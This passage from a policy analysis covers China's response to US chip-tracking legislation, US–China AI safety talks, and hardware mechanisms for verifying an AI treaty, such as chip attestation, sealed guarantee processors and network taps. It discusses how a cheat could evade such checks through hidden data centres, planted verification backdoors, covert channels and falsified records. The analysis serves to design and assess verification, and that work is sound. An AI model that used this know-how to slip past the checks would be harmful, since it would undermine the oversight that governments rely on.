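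The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June was a proposed amendment to the House's defence bill. In July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by Sen. Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate's managers would include the act in their own package of amendments, along with two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

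Reports in November differed on whether the Senate's defense bill included the act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described the act as already in the Senate's version. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* placed it in the managers' package and called its inclusion possible. Both reports could be correct if the managers had adopted the act but Congress had not yet settled the final text.

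Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), from the same day, quotes one advocate who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 percent. The White House had commented on some of the bills without endorsing them. Lawmakers and advocates attributed the new momentum partly to reports that Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, an allegation that Beijing rejected.

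Beijing has repeatedly denounced the three chip measures as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers China's reaction in July to the plan to put them in the defence bill. The chipmaking-equipment bill threatens China's industry more directly than chip tracking does, so Beijing's protest against all three measures is weak evidence of its view on tracking alone.

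### Fear of backdoors, support for Chinese chips, or bargaining

Chinese officials may have discouraged purchases because they feared hidden functions in the chips. In July 2025, China's security ministry issued a warning, the United States published a plan to explore location checks, and China then summoned Nvidia, citing American proposals. This sequence fits that explanation well, and officials also knew the history of Crypto AG and Dual_EC. But if fear was the main cause, Beijing would probably have said what proof would satisfy it, and it published no such standard.

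Chinese companies also went on renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, often in Southeast Asia. The practice was common enough that the Commerce Department wrote a new rule against it in November 2026. A backdoor that stole data would work as well in Malaysia as in Shanghai, so Chinese officials who feared mainly for their companies' secrets would have had reason to stop the renting too. The renting would have worried officials less if they feared a remote shutdown, because switching off a Malaysian data centre would not stop computers in China.

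Support for domestic chipmakers better explains why the pressure was so long and broad. Geopolitechs notes that suspicion of the H20 grew in China after two US cabinet members publicly called it an outdated chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth. That gave Beijing an industrial reason to refuse it. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to the Townhall column. The 880,000 foreign chips that Washington had licensed equalled about nine months of Huawei's shipments at that rate, and many were probably more powerful, so admitting them would have taken a large share of Huawei's market. But Huawei's growth does not prove that Beijing planned it, because American restrictions were also keeping Nvidia out.

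The timing supports the bargaining explanation. The regulator acted two weeks after Washington lifted its block, while the two governments were negotiating, and used a procedure that it could drop without losing anything. But if Beijing wanted access to better chips, the H200 licences gave it much of what it could have hoped for, and hardly any trade followed. China's commerce ministry had also denied that Washington lifted the H20 block at China's request. Beijing might have been bargaining for something else, such as looser restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which would make the unused licences less surprising.

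The Micron case weakens any explanation that depends on the tracking bill. China's regulator failed the American company on security grounds two years before the bill existed, over memory chips that nobody had proposed to track. The bill gave officials a specific argument to quote in 2025, but they had been willing to act without one.

Beijing's treatment of the H20 and the H200 is the best test so far of whether it feared backdoors or was protecting Huawei. Nvidia designed both chips under the same American laws, so a government worried about backdoors should have treated them alike. A government protecting Huawei would block the H20, which Huawei could match, and admit some H200s, which it could not. Beijing reportedly cleared a first batch of H200s in January, which suggests protection, but none had been delivered by May, so the comparison is incomplete.

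Several future observations would separate the explanations more cleanly:

- If Beijing named the tests an Nvidia chip must pass and let companies buy it once it passed, fear was probably the main obstacle.
- If a chip passed a thorough examination and officials still steered companies to Huawei, the examination was never the obstacle.
- If purchases resumed straight after an American trade concession, with no examination, the security complaint was mostly a bargaining position.
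- If officials checked Huawei's own firmware and update servers with equal rigour, their concern would look less like protection for a Chinese company.

The bill's passage would be a weak test because Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres had already fallen to almost nothing.

On present evidence, the aim of supporting Chinese chips probably explains more of China's response than fear or bargaining does. It explains why commercial companies came under pressure and why the complaints included the chip's quality and energy use. The fear is probably real, since the regulator described functions that American politicians had openly requested, though officials can also find a real fear convenient.

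Sharing source code and sample chips and allowing joint inspections could reduce Chinese fears of backdoors, but would not bring Nvidia back into a market that Beijing had reserved for Huawei. As Chinese data centres fill with Huawei chips, a check inside Nvidia's products would also cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. To verify a treaty, the Americans would need to rely on Chinese hardware, or on devices outside the chip, much sooner than designs for export enforcement assume.

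### One signal under export controls and under a treaty

The same location reading would mean opposite things under export controls and under a treaty. Suppose a Chinese company runs 20,000 Nvidia chips that a reseller in Malaysia diverted in breach of American law. If one of those chips sent a signed reply from Shanghai, the reply would be evidence of a crime under the Chip Security Act, but it would show that China was complying with a treaty that required each side to declare its chips.

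China would then have to choose between declaring the 20,000 chips, which would expose the reseller and help Washington close the route, and omitting them, which would breach the treaty on the first day. The American export rules would give China a reason to hide the chips even if it had no wish to exceed the treaty's limit. An inspector who found them could not easily tell which motive China had.

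The two uses also differ in what happens after a reading. A treaty partner that doubts a report can ask for an explanation or an inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse the next licence, and CBO expects the act to lead to more refusals. Foster's later plan would make a chip's ability to run depend on its licence. Beijing therefore has some reason to regard location data as the first stage of a system for denying it chips, even if the function can only report. It has already said so in public, and officials who later accepted a similar function would have to explain to their security ministry what had changed.

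Yet a check designed for export controls could be useful in a treaty. Rehman, who wants the bureau's optional record of chips and users to be compulsory, argues that the record could later help verify a treaty. By then, exporters would also know which methods work at scale and how often compliant chips fail the check. A treaty could reuse the timing method with different keys and servers, and many governments already run American security technology designed for other purposes.

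In 2025 and 2026, China was also responding to terms that no arms control treaty would have offered. Soviet officials accepted CargoScan after negotiating its specification, examining the equipment and winning inspection rights in return. Nobody offered Beijing access to the H20's design files, or a matching check on chips in American data centres, in return for accepting the check. China's refusal is good evidence about a mechanism that one side imposes for its own purposes, but much weaker evidence about one that both sides negotiate.

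A treaty could bar either side from using data collected under it to enforce export controls, but China would have to trust the office that received the data to obey that rule. If that office were the Bureau of Industry and Security, the officials receiving the data would also decide which Chinese companies may buy chips.

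## What officials, scholars and joint expert groups say they would accept

Beijing and Washington arranged talks on the dangers of AI while they were quarrelling over Nvidia's chips, and their leaders discussed the subject at all three of their meetings in 2026. Neither government has published a means of checking whether the other keeps the resulting promises, and no serving official of either appears to have said in public whether a mechanism built by the other would be acceptable. Officials have mostly explained why they distrust each other. Scholars and former officials have described what might work, but they speak only for themselves.

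### Three summits

The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024. That November they reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats the agreement as a possible starting point for talks on other military uses.

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington had issued no parallel statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to the aisafetychina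 newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the two governments agreed days later, at the Washington summit, to continue the talks and set up an incident channel. In China's account, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two sides could also work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *Always under human control*).

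An incident channel requires much less of either side than verification does. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would send Beijing a message, and Beijing could compare it with what it saw on the hospital's network. Nobody would have to run a foreign device. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), told Lim and Kok that the system requires the two countries only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, not to establish strategic trust first.

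A government can report only the AI incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law requires such reports. China has more power over its companies but divides supervision among several ministries and agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. Lim and Kok note that earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

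Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the official news agency, reports a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. On the same day Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

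The promise may hold anyway, because each government has its own reasons to keep its generals in charge of its weapons. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a limit on training AI models would hold, since a state that cheated on such a limit might gain a lead over its rival.

### Reasons officials give for distrust

Xi set out China's main reservation in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for AI to remain under human control, and he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke in The Korea Times. The column also reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the state-television-linked social media account that had attacked the H20, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In September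 the same account said substantive discussions could take place only after the United States showed that safety rules bind its own AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The account is not an official spokesman, and Beijing has not formally adopted its condition.

American proposals gave some support to the fear of containment. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for cooperating with China to slow AI development, but he also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling China advanced chips. A Chinese official could read this as a plan in which China would accept inspections and remain short of chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

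Xi also asked in July for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such remarks as evidence that China wants to coordinate. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it had reason to choose encouraging remarks. Xi's call for monitoring systems does not show whether China would accept one designed abroad.

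David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objected on Fox News in September that China had already rejected slowing down and that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Trump has argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Bessent gave a different reason in November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

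Sacks is right about present checks. Baker and colleagues also expect a determined state to defeat them, but think research could improve them. Sacks was arguing against a slowdown, and the difficulty of verification helped his case. He had sounded more hopeful in an earlier interview, saying the US and China could find common ground, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

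The Chinese and American governments have both acted against each other's AI software. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude model, and that the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), the Pentagon and other American agencies ban Chinese models from government systems, and some state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban, citing TikTok. MacCarthy also reports that Airbnb uses an Alibaba model for customer service, and that Chinese researchers reach American models through foreign intermediaries without the authorities stopping them. People on both sides use a rival's software when it is useful to them, but a verification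 tool used under a treaty would need approval from the security officials who issue the bans.

### Papers by Chinese and Western experts together

Chinese specialists have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language report from CISS. Each side also published three studies of AI terminology. This work is slow, but the British and Norwegian mock inspection showed why shared definitions matter.

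The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War prepared the ground for several arms control treaties. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024) called for independent research on verification and independent audits of safety claims. A scientist can support that research without trusting any particular state's instrument.

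Foreigners often find it hard to tell how much official backing a Chinese expert has. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and other prominent figures helped to shape. Its relationship to the government remains unclear.

The most direct joint treatment of the subject is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, by the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues. Its twelve authors, who include Chinese scholars such as Wang Dong and Lu Chuanying, start from past cooperation between the two countries and then ask how a broad aim can become a concrete claim that somebody could check.

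The understanding on military decisions shows how much work that step can take. "A human being is involved" is too vague to check. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and what involvement means, for example that a named officer approves each strike order. They would then need a record, such as a digital signature on every order. Someone would have to show the other side that every order was signed, without revealing the orders. Even then, a signature would prove only that the officer's key was used, possibly by a computer program.

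Shih and colleagues distinguish three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they regard as complementary. In broad terms, oversight relies on people and institutions, proof on mathematics, and infrastructure on the machines that do the computing. Suppose a treaty limits the amount of computation that a company may use to train one model:

- For oversight, auditors could read the company's records and interview its engineers. They would need access to the company, but no foreign device would have to enter its machines.
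- For proof, the company could use cryptography to show that the entries in its log add up to less than the limit, while keeping the log secret. The result would still be worthless if the log were false.
- For infrastructure, the chips or meters beside them could record the computation as it happened. That would provide the data for the proof, but both sides would have to trust whoever built the recorder.

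Who built the mechanism therefore matters least for oversight and most for infrastructure. But oversight has another weakness, since an auditor who sees only what the company shows him can miss a second data centre.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop mechanisms through research that both trust. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements both sides could accept will need further research, testing, and contact with public authorities and industry. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already judged verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals. Such cooperation is difficult partly because engineers test a mechanism by trying to defeat it. If Chinese and American engineers did this together, each side would also learn ways to cheat,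 and either might keep its best attack secret, as reviewers suspected the NSA of doing with its ciphers.

### Proposals from individual scholars

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) comes closest to a Chinese answer on whether one country's mechanism would be enough. Dong Ting, an associate professor at CISS, writes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong argues that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check offers Washington little reassurance, however sincere it is.

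Dong thinks the usual advice to build trust before cooperating has the order wrong, because Cold War arms control began without trust. The article proposes tamper-resistant records of which model ran and what it did, and tests that third parties can repeat. A developer could use cryptography to prove facts about these records while keeping the model secret.

These proposals concern the testing of AI models, and Dong does not discuss chips that report their location or count computation. Support for shared tests is therefore weak evidence that Chinese experts would accept a foreign verification circuit. The two subjects are still related, because whether a record of which model ran can be trusted depends on the machine that produced it.

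Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the same centre, puts more weight on politics. She expects progress in official talks to depend on a minimum of mutual confidence, and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. She proposes a joint technical working group and wants researchers to be able to meet in third countries without risking trouble when they travel later. She also criticises her own government for publishing no clear agenda for the dialogue, which, she writes, leaves the United States to shape much of it.

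Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a pact could work without trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and on development steps that each must pause when the signs appear. Perfect verification is impossible, she argues, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each country is better off complying. This aim leaves open who would build the detection tools. Coe and Vaynman's model of deterrence follows the same logic.

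Some of Wagman's warning signs would be much easier to observe than others. An unusual rise in chip use might show in a data centre's power consumption, but a rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own would be visible only inside a company. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators in AI laboratories, with continuing access during training. Current Chinese rules give outside evaluators no such role, according to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. Placing a Chinese evaluator in an American laboratory, or the reverse, would be a much larger step.

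American specialists on China are generally more doubtful. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly judges that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. It recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks on its own. Neither would then need to rely on an instrument in the other's data centres, although each could still suspect the other of doing nothing. Thorbecke would address that suspicion through openness, and notes that only five of ten leading Chinese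 developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

No published survey or set of structured interviews appears to have asked Chinese or American experts whether they would accept a verification mechanism that the other country had built.

### How well statements predict decisions

Officials can easily change what they say. Soviet officials once called early inspections espionage but later let Americans scan missiles at Votkinsk. What Sacks and Yuyuan Tantian said in September 2026, in the days around a summit, may therefore reflect bargaining positions more than what either government would finally sign.

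Expert opinion is biased in a different way. People who join a joint paper or a private dialogue already favour cooperation, so agreement among them probably overstates agreement among their colleagues. Dong and Xiao both wrote in English, partly for foreign readers. Their concessions are the most informative passages, because a scholar writing only to defend China's position would have left them out. Dong accepts that a pledge without outside checks would not reassure Washington, and Xiao complains that Beijing lacks an agenda.

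Yuyuan Tantian says it wants the United States to bind its own companies before serious talks begin, while Sacks says he would not restrain American companies without a way to verify China's restraint. A better chip could help with Sacks's objection but not with Yuyuan Tantian's, which concerns who has to obey the rules. Washington could meet that objection only by regulating its own laboratories.

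## Unilateral, open, joint and duplicate designs compared

Sacks's objection that Washington could not verify Chinese restraint is partly about engineering. Engineers have proposed several kinds of check that two rivals might both use. They differ mainly in who designs, makes, runs and inspects the instrument, and most exist only on paper. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as meters inside the chip and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, were the least mature.

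### Four tasks and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations in the first three tasks but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, the treaty's effective detection rate is about 30 percent.

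Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

- security features inside AI chips
- network taps, which copy data passing between machines
- sensors that record physical quantities such as electric power
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Who built the equipment matters for chips, taps and sensors, but whistleblowers, interviews and spies need little new technology and work no matter who made the chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, so a company that broke a treaty with a project that size would have to keep many people quiet. It could respond by using a small, closely watched team, and AI tools may reduce the number of engineers it needs.

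### An American design opened afterwards

Nvidia already sells chips that can sign a statement of the software they are running, a feature called attestation. The company could publish the firmware and the designs of the security circuits so that Chinese engineers could search them for faults. Bucknall and colleagues cite a distant precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its electronic locks, which were meant to prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. But Moscow could build its own locks from the design, whereas a Chinese data centre would receive finished chips.

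Engineers describe a circuit's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Software turns the description into a list of connected components and then into a layout, which the factory prints in silicon. Laboratories can compare a sample chip with its layout, though the Bochum team missed some changes on the newest chip it examined. They would also have to check that the layout follows from the published description. To do so, Chinese engineers could run the design software again, but Baker and colleagues note that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

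Inspectors could save effort by examining only the security circuit, but they would then have to confirm that it really controls the chip and isn't a decoy. Firmware poses a similar problem, because the first piece to run helps measure itself, so a corrupted version could pass as clean. Baker and colleagues suggest that engineers may have to open sample chips and read that piece directly from memory.

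Publishing the design also wouldn't stop whoever holds the root key from certifying a fake machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, adds that such a machine could join a network undetected, although it could not necessarily read data already inside a genuine machine. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the designer's key and letting an agreed verifier approve firmware instead. The two sides could also compute the reference values together by simulating a correct start-up.

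This is the most mature option, since the chips are already on sale, but their security is poor by treaty standards. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Engineers can fix some firmware after delivery but usually can't fix a circuit. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

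### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed casing

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put the checking function in a separate *guarantee processor* between the AI chip and everything the chip connects to (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). This processor can read all the data and instructions that go in or out, and it signs statements about them. A tamper-proof casing encloses both chips and wipes the signing key if anybody breaks in.

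To check a training run, each guarantee processor would record what its own chip did. The processors would exchange authenticated totals and produce a joint statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. The verifier would learn that the total was under the limit, but not the exact figure. In the mildest version, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor issues a signed certificate, and the owner decides whether to show it.

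Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and every party to be able to monitor the factories. A guarantee processor is better suited to inspection than an Nvidia chip because engineers can design it to be inspected. It must still run fast enough for its calculations, and it must keep up with the AI chip if it also encrypts that chip's traffic. That speed may require a modern manufacturing process, which would make the finished processor harder to examine under a microscope.

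The stronger versions also enforce rules. The guarantee processor could refuse to run a forbidden job, and the casing could respond to tampering by blowing fuses that permanently destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper detector separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also suggest that each device might have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign each update, either could shut down the other's data centres within three months by refusing. If one signature were enough, either could change the rules alone. One of the baseline rules Petrie and colleagues consider would permanently allow certain workloads, which would limit the damage but also limit what a later treaty could forbid.

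The host would have to trust that no group of other states could change the rules against it, and that the casing would never destroy a chip by mistake. The verifier would have to trust that the casing can resist a government with years of physical access, and that the AI chip has no connection that bypasses the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues count only $4.1 million in research grants that year.

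### Network taps and re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can monitor a data centre's network cables without modifying its chips. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any AI data centre, either at its connection to the outside world or between the machines inside. The verifier supplies the taps, and the host inspects them before installation and dismantles a random sample.

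Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for the outside connection that works as follows:

1. The tap computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every message entering or leaving the data centre, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The host stores the messages themselves.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host must submit the matching messages to a secure facility.
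4. Computers there confirm that the messages fit the hashes and that the declared work would have produced them.

The host can't rewrite its records, because it can't find a different message with the same hash. By the sampling formula used for chip registries, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that has falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handles.

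The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the work. Taps between the chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues warn that some of these connections are proprietary or packaged with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware. The taps would also need unencrypted data or the decryption keys, and a large installation could need millions of them.

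Taps show what passed along a cable, but inspectors must still check whether it matches the declared work. They can do this by re-running random segments of the computing a company did to train models or serve customers. That requires a cluster that both sides trust, because the host has to load secret models and data into it. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the computers, to prevent falsified results. The host would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and other outside communication, and check people as they leave.

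Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order" and list it among the projects that must start early. It has several unsolved problems:

- The verifier may need the host's brand of chip to repeat a calculation, and that chip may contain a backdoor. It could translate the program to run on its own chips instead. It could also imitate the host's chips in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing.
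- Chips from different makers round numbers differently, so an honest repeat may not match exactly. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, design a check that accepts small differences. A cheat could try to hide inside the tolerance.
- A company might invent plausible results for training that never happened, so inspectors need further tests for faked records.

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their scheme combines narrow-purpose hardware inside data centres with a mutually verified data centre for the checks. Pilots have begun. Amodo's trial system will combine taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms and publishes both its failures and its successes. In a status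 report cited in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo finds significant progress on the algorithms but rates the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as not on track. It also says that attack tests on recomputation have not started.

### Each side builds its own instrument

With duplicate instruments, neither side has to trust the other's circuits. The INF rules on weighing missiles similarly let the host connect its own scale in line with the inspectors'. Under an AI treaty, an American tap and a Chinese tap would read the same cable, and a record would count only if both produced the same hash.

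This protects both governments. If the Chinese host alters a record, the record no longer matches the hash from the American tap. If the American tap hides a Chinese company's secrets in its message, the message differs from the one the Chinese tap computes. The builder can't hide data in a correct hash, because anyone who has the original message can calculate what the hash should be.

Cankaya and colleagues add protection against less obvious channels. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass with no processor, gives the host a copy of everything sent to the verifier without letting the host interfere. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites any fields whose values the sender could choose, since either could carry a hidden message. The replacement values must be random, so the two sides choose them with a *coin-flip protocol*. Usually, each side picks a secret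 number and sends the other a hash of it, then they reveal and combine the numbers. Neither can steer the result, because each commits to a number before seeing the other's. Work on such gateways goes back partly to Simmons's 1984 writing on hidden messages.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, extends the idea to the whole system. Each side would treat any information-processing chip made outside its own country as untrusted, even after inspection. Each would have its own computers in the evaluation room, and both sides' computers would have to reach the same verdict. Cankaya wants the added equipment to use existing parts and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

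The two governments would still need to trust the wiring. Both taps are useless if a cable bypasses them, so guards and cameras would have to watch the building. The requirement for domestic manufacture is also hard to meet, because American companies have many of their chips made in Taiwan, though it would be easier to meet for the small circuits in a tap than for the computers in the evaluation room.

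Two instruments also disagree more often than one fails, because a fault in either causes a disagreement. Suppose a data centre has 100 tapped cables with two taps on each, and each tap develops a fault once every 1,000 days. The treaty office would see a disagreement roughly every five days. Cankaya considers this a serious weakness, since a cheat could blame a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. He wants the parties to measure normal error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate each disagreement until they find either a technical fault or malice.

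### Joint design and a neutral operator

Joint design would let both sides examine an instrument before anybody builds it. Bucknall and colleagues think this would increase trust, especially if cooperation started deep in the hardware and software the instrument depends on. But a partner could also plant what they call "verification backdoors", weaknesses that would later let it fake compliance. The partner would know the design in detail and have a say in every choice, so it could propose a weakness that looked like a sensible compromise.

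Bucknall and colleagues would reduce the risk by developing everything in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The payments would need to be large, because a government could pay much more to keep a flaw secret than companies usually offer for reporting one. Baker and colleagues report that companies with such schemes rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. Joint design would require each side to explain some of its existing hardware, which might expose other weaknesses. It has the closest nuclear precedents, including the British and Norwegian information barrier, but one of them, the AVNG, took eight years and could be used to answer only three fixed questions.

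A neutral operator, such as a third country or an international agency, could run the instrument, hold the keys, choose the samples and report the results. Harack and colleagues also consider a neutral location for the mutually verified data centre. Baker and colleagues think hosts would more easily believe that a third party was acting in good faith, but expect it to take longer to set up and to lack a major power's intelligence services. Petrie and colleagues consider an institution that all major powers would trust extremely difficult to find, a caution the Crypto AG affair supports, so they propose hardware instead.

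A compromise would be a national verification office that hired citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A neutral operator's equipment would still contain whatever its suppliers had built into it, so Beijing would have the same doubts about the circuit if a neutral agency ran Nvidia's attestation.

### Chips made in China

Washington cannot use an American mechanism on American chips to monitor Chinese-made chips. With Huawei's shipments growing and Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres near zero, most of the new AI chips that Chinese companies buy openly are probably Chinese. Their share of China's total computing power is less certain, because older and smuggled Nvidia chips are still running and a Huawei processor may be less powerful than an Nvidia one.

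A Chinese company with both Nvidia and Huawei chips could train a forbidden model on the Huawei chips while attestations from its Nvidia chips accurately showed no violation. To rely on attestation for the Huawei chips too, the United States would have to ask Huawei for the same disclosures that China would want from Nvidia.

An untrusted chipmaker can also mislead inspectors about how fast its chips are. Many checks estimate computation by multiplying the hours a chip worked by the operations it performs per hour. If Huawei declared half the true speed, inspectors would record only half the computation. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning a chip to work out its real capacity.

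Taps and power sensors work better with a mix of chips, because cables and power lines are much the same whoever made the processor. The advantage is smaller when inspectors re-run work, because Nvidia chips cannot directly run a program written for Huawei chips.

### A worked example: a cap on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run of more than 10^24 operations (single additions or multiplications of two numbers). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. This rule is one kind of compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the agreement must specify which types of chip it covers.

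Suppose a data centre in western China has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 10^15 useful operations per second. The number of chip-days needed to reach the cap is

10^24 / (10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 11,600.

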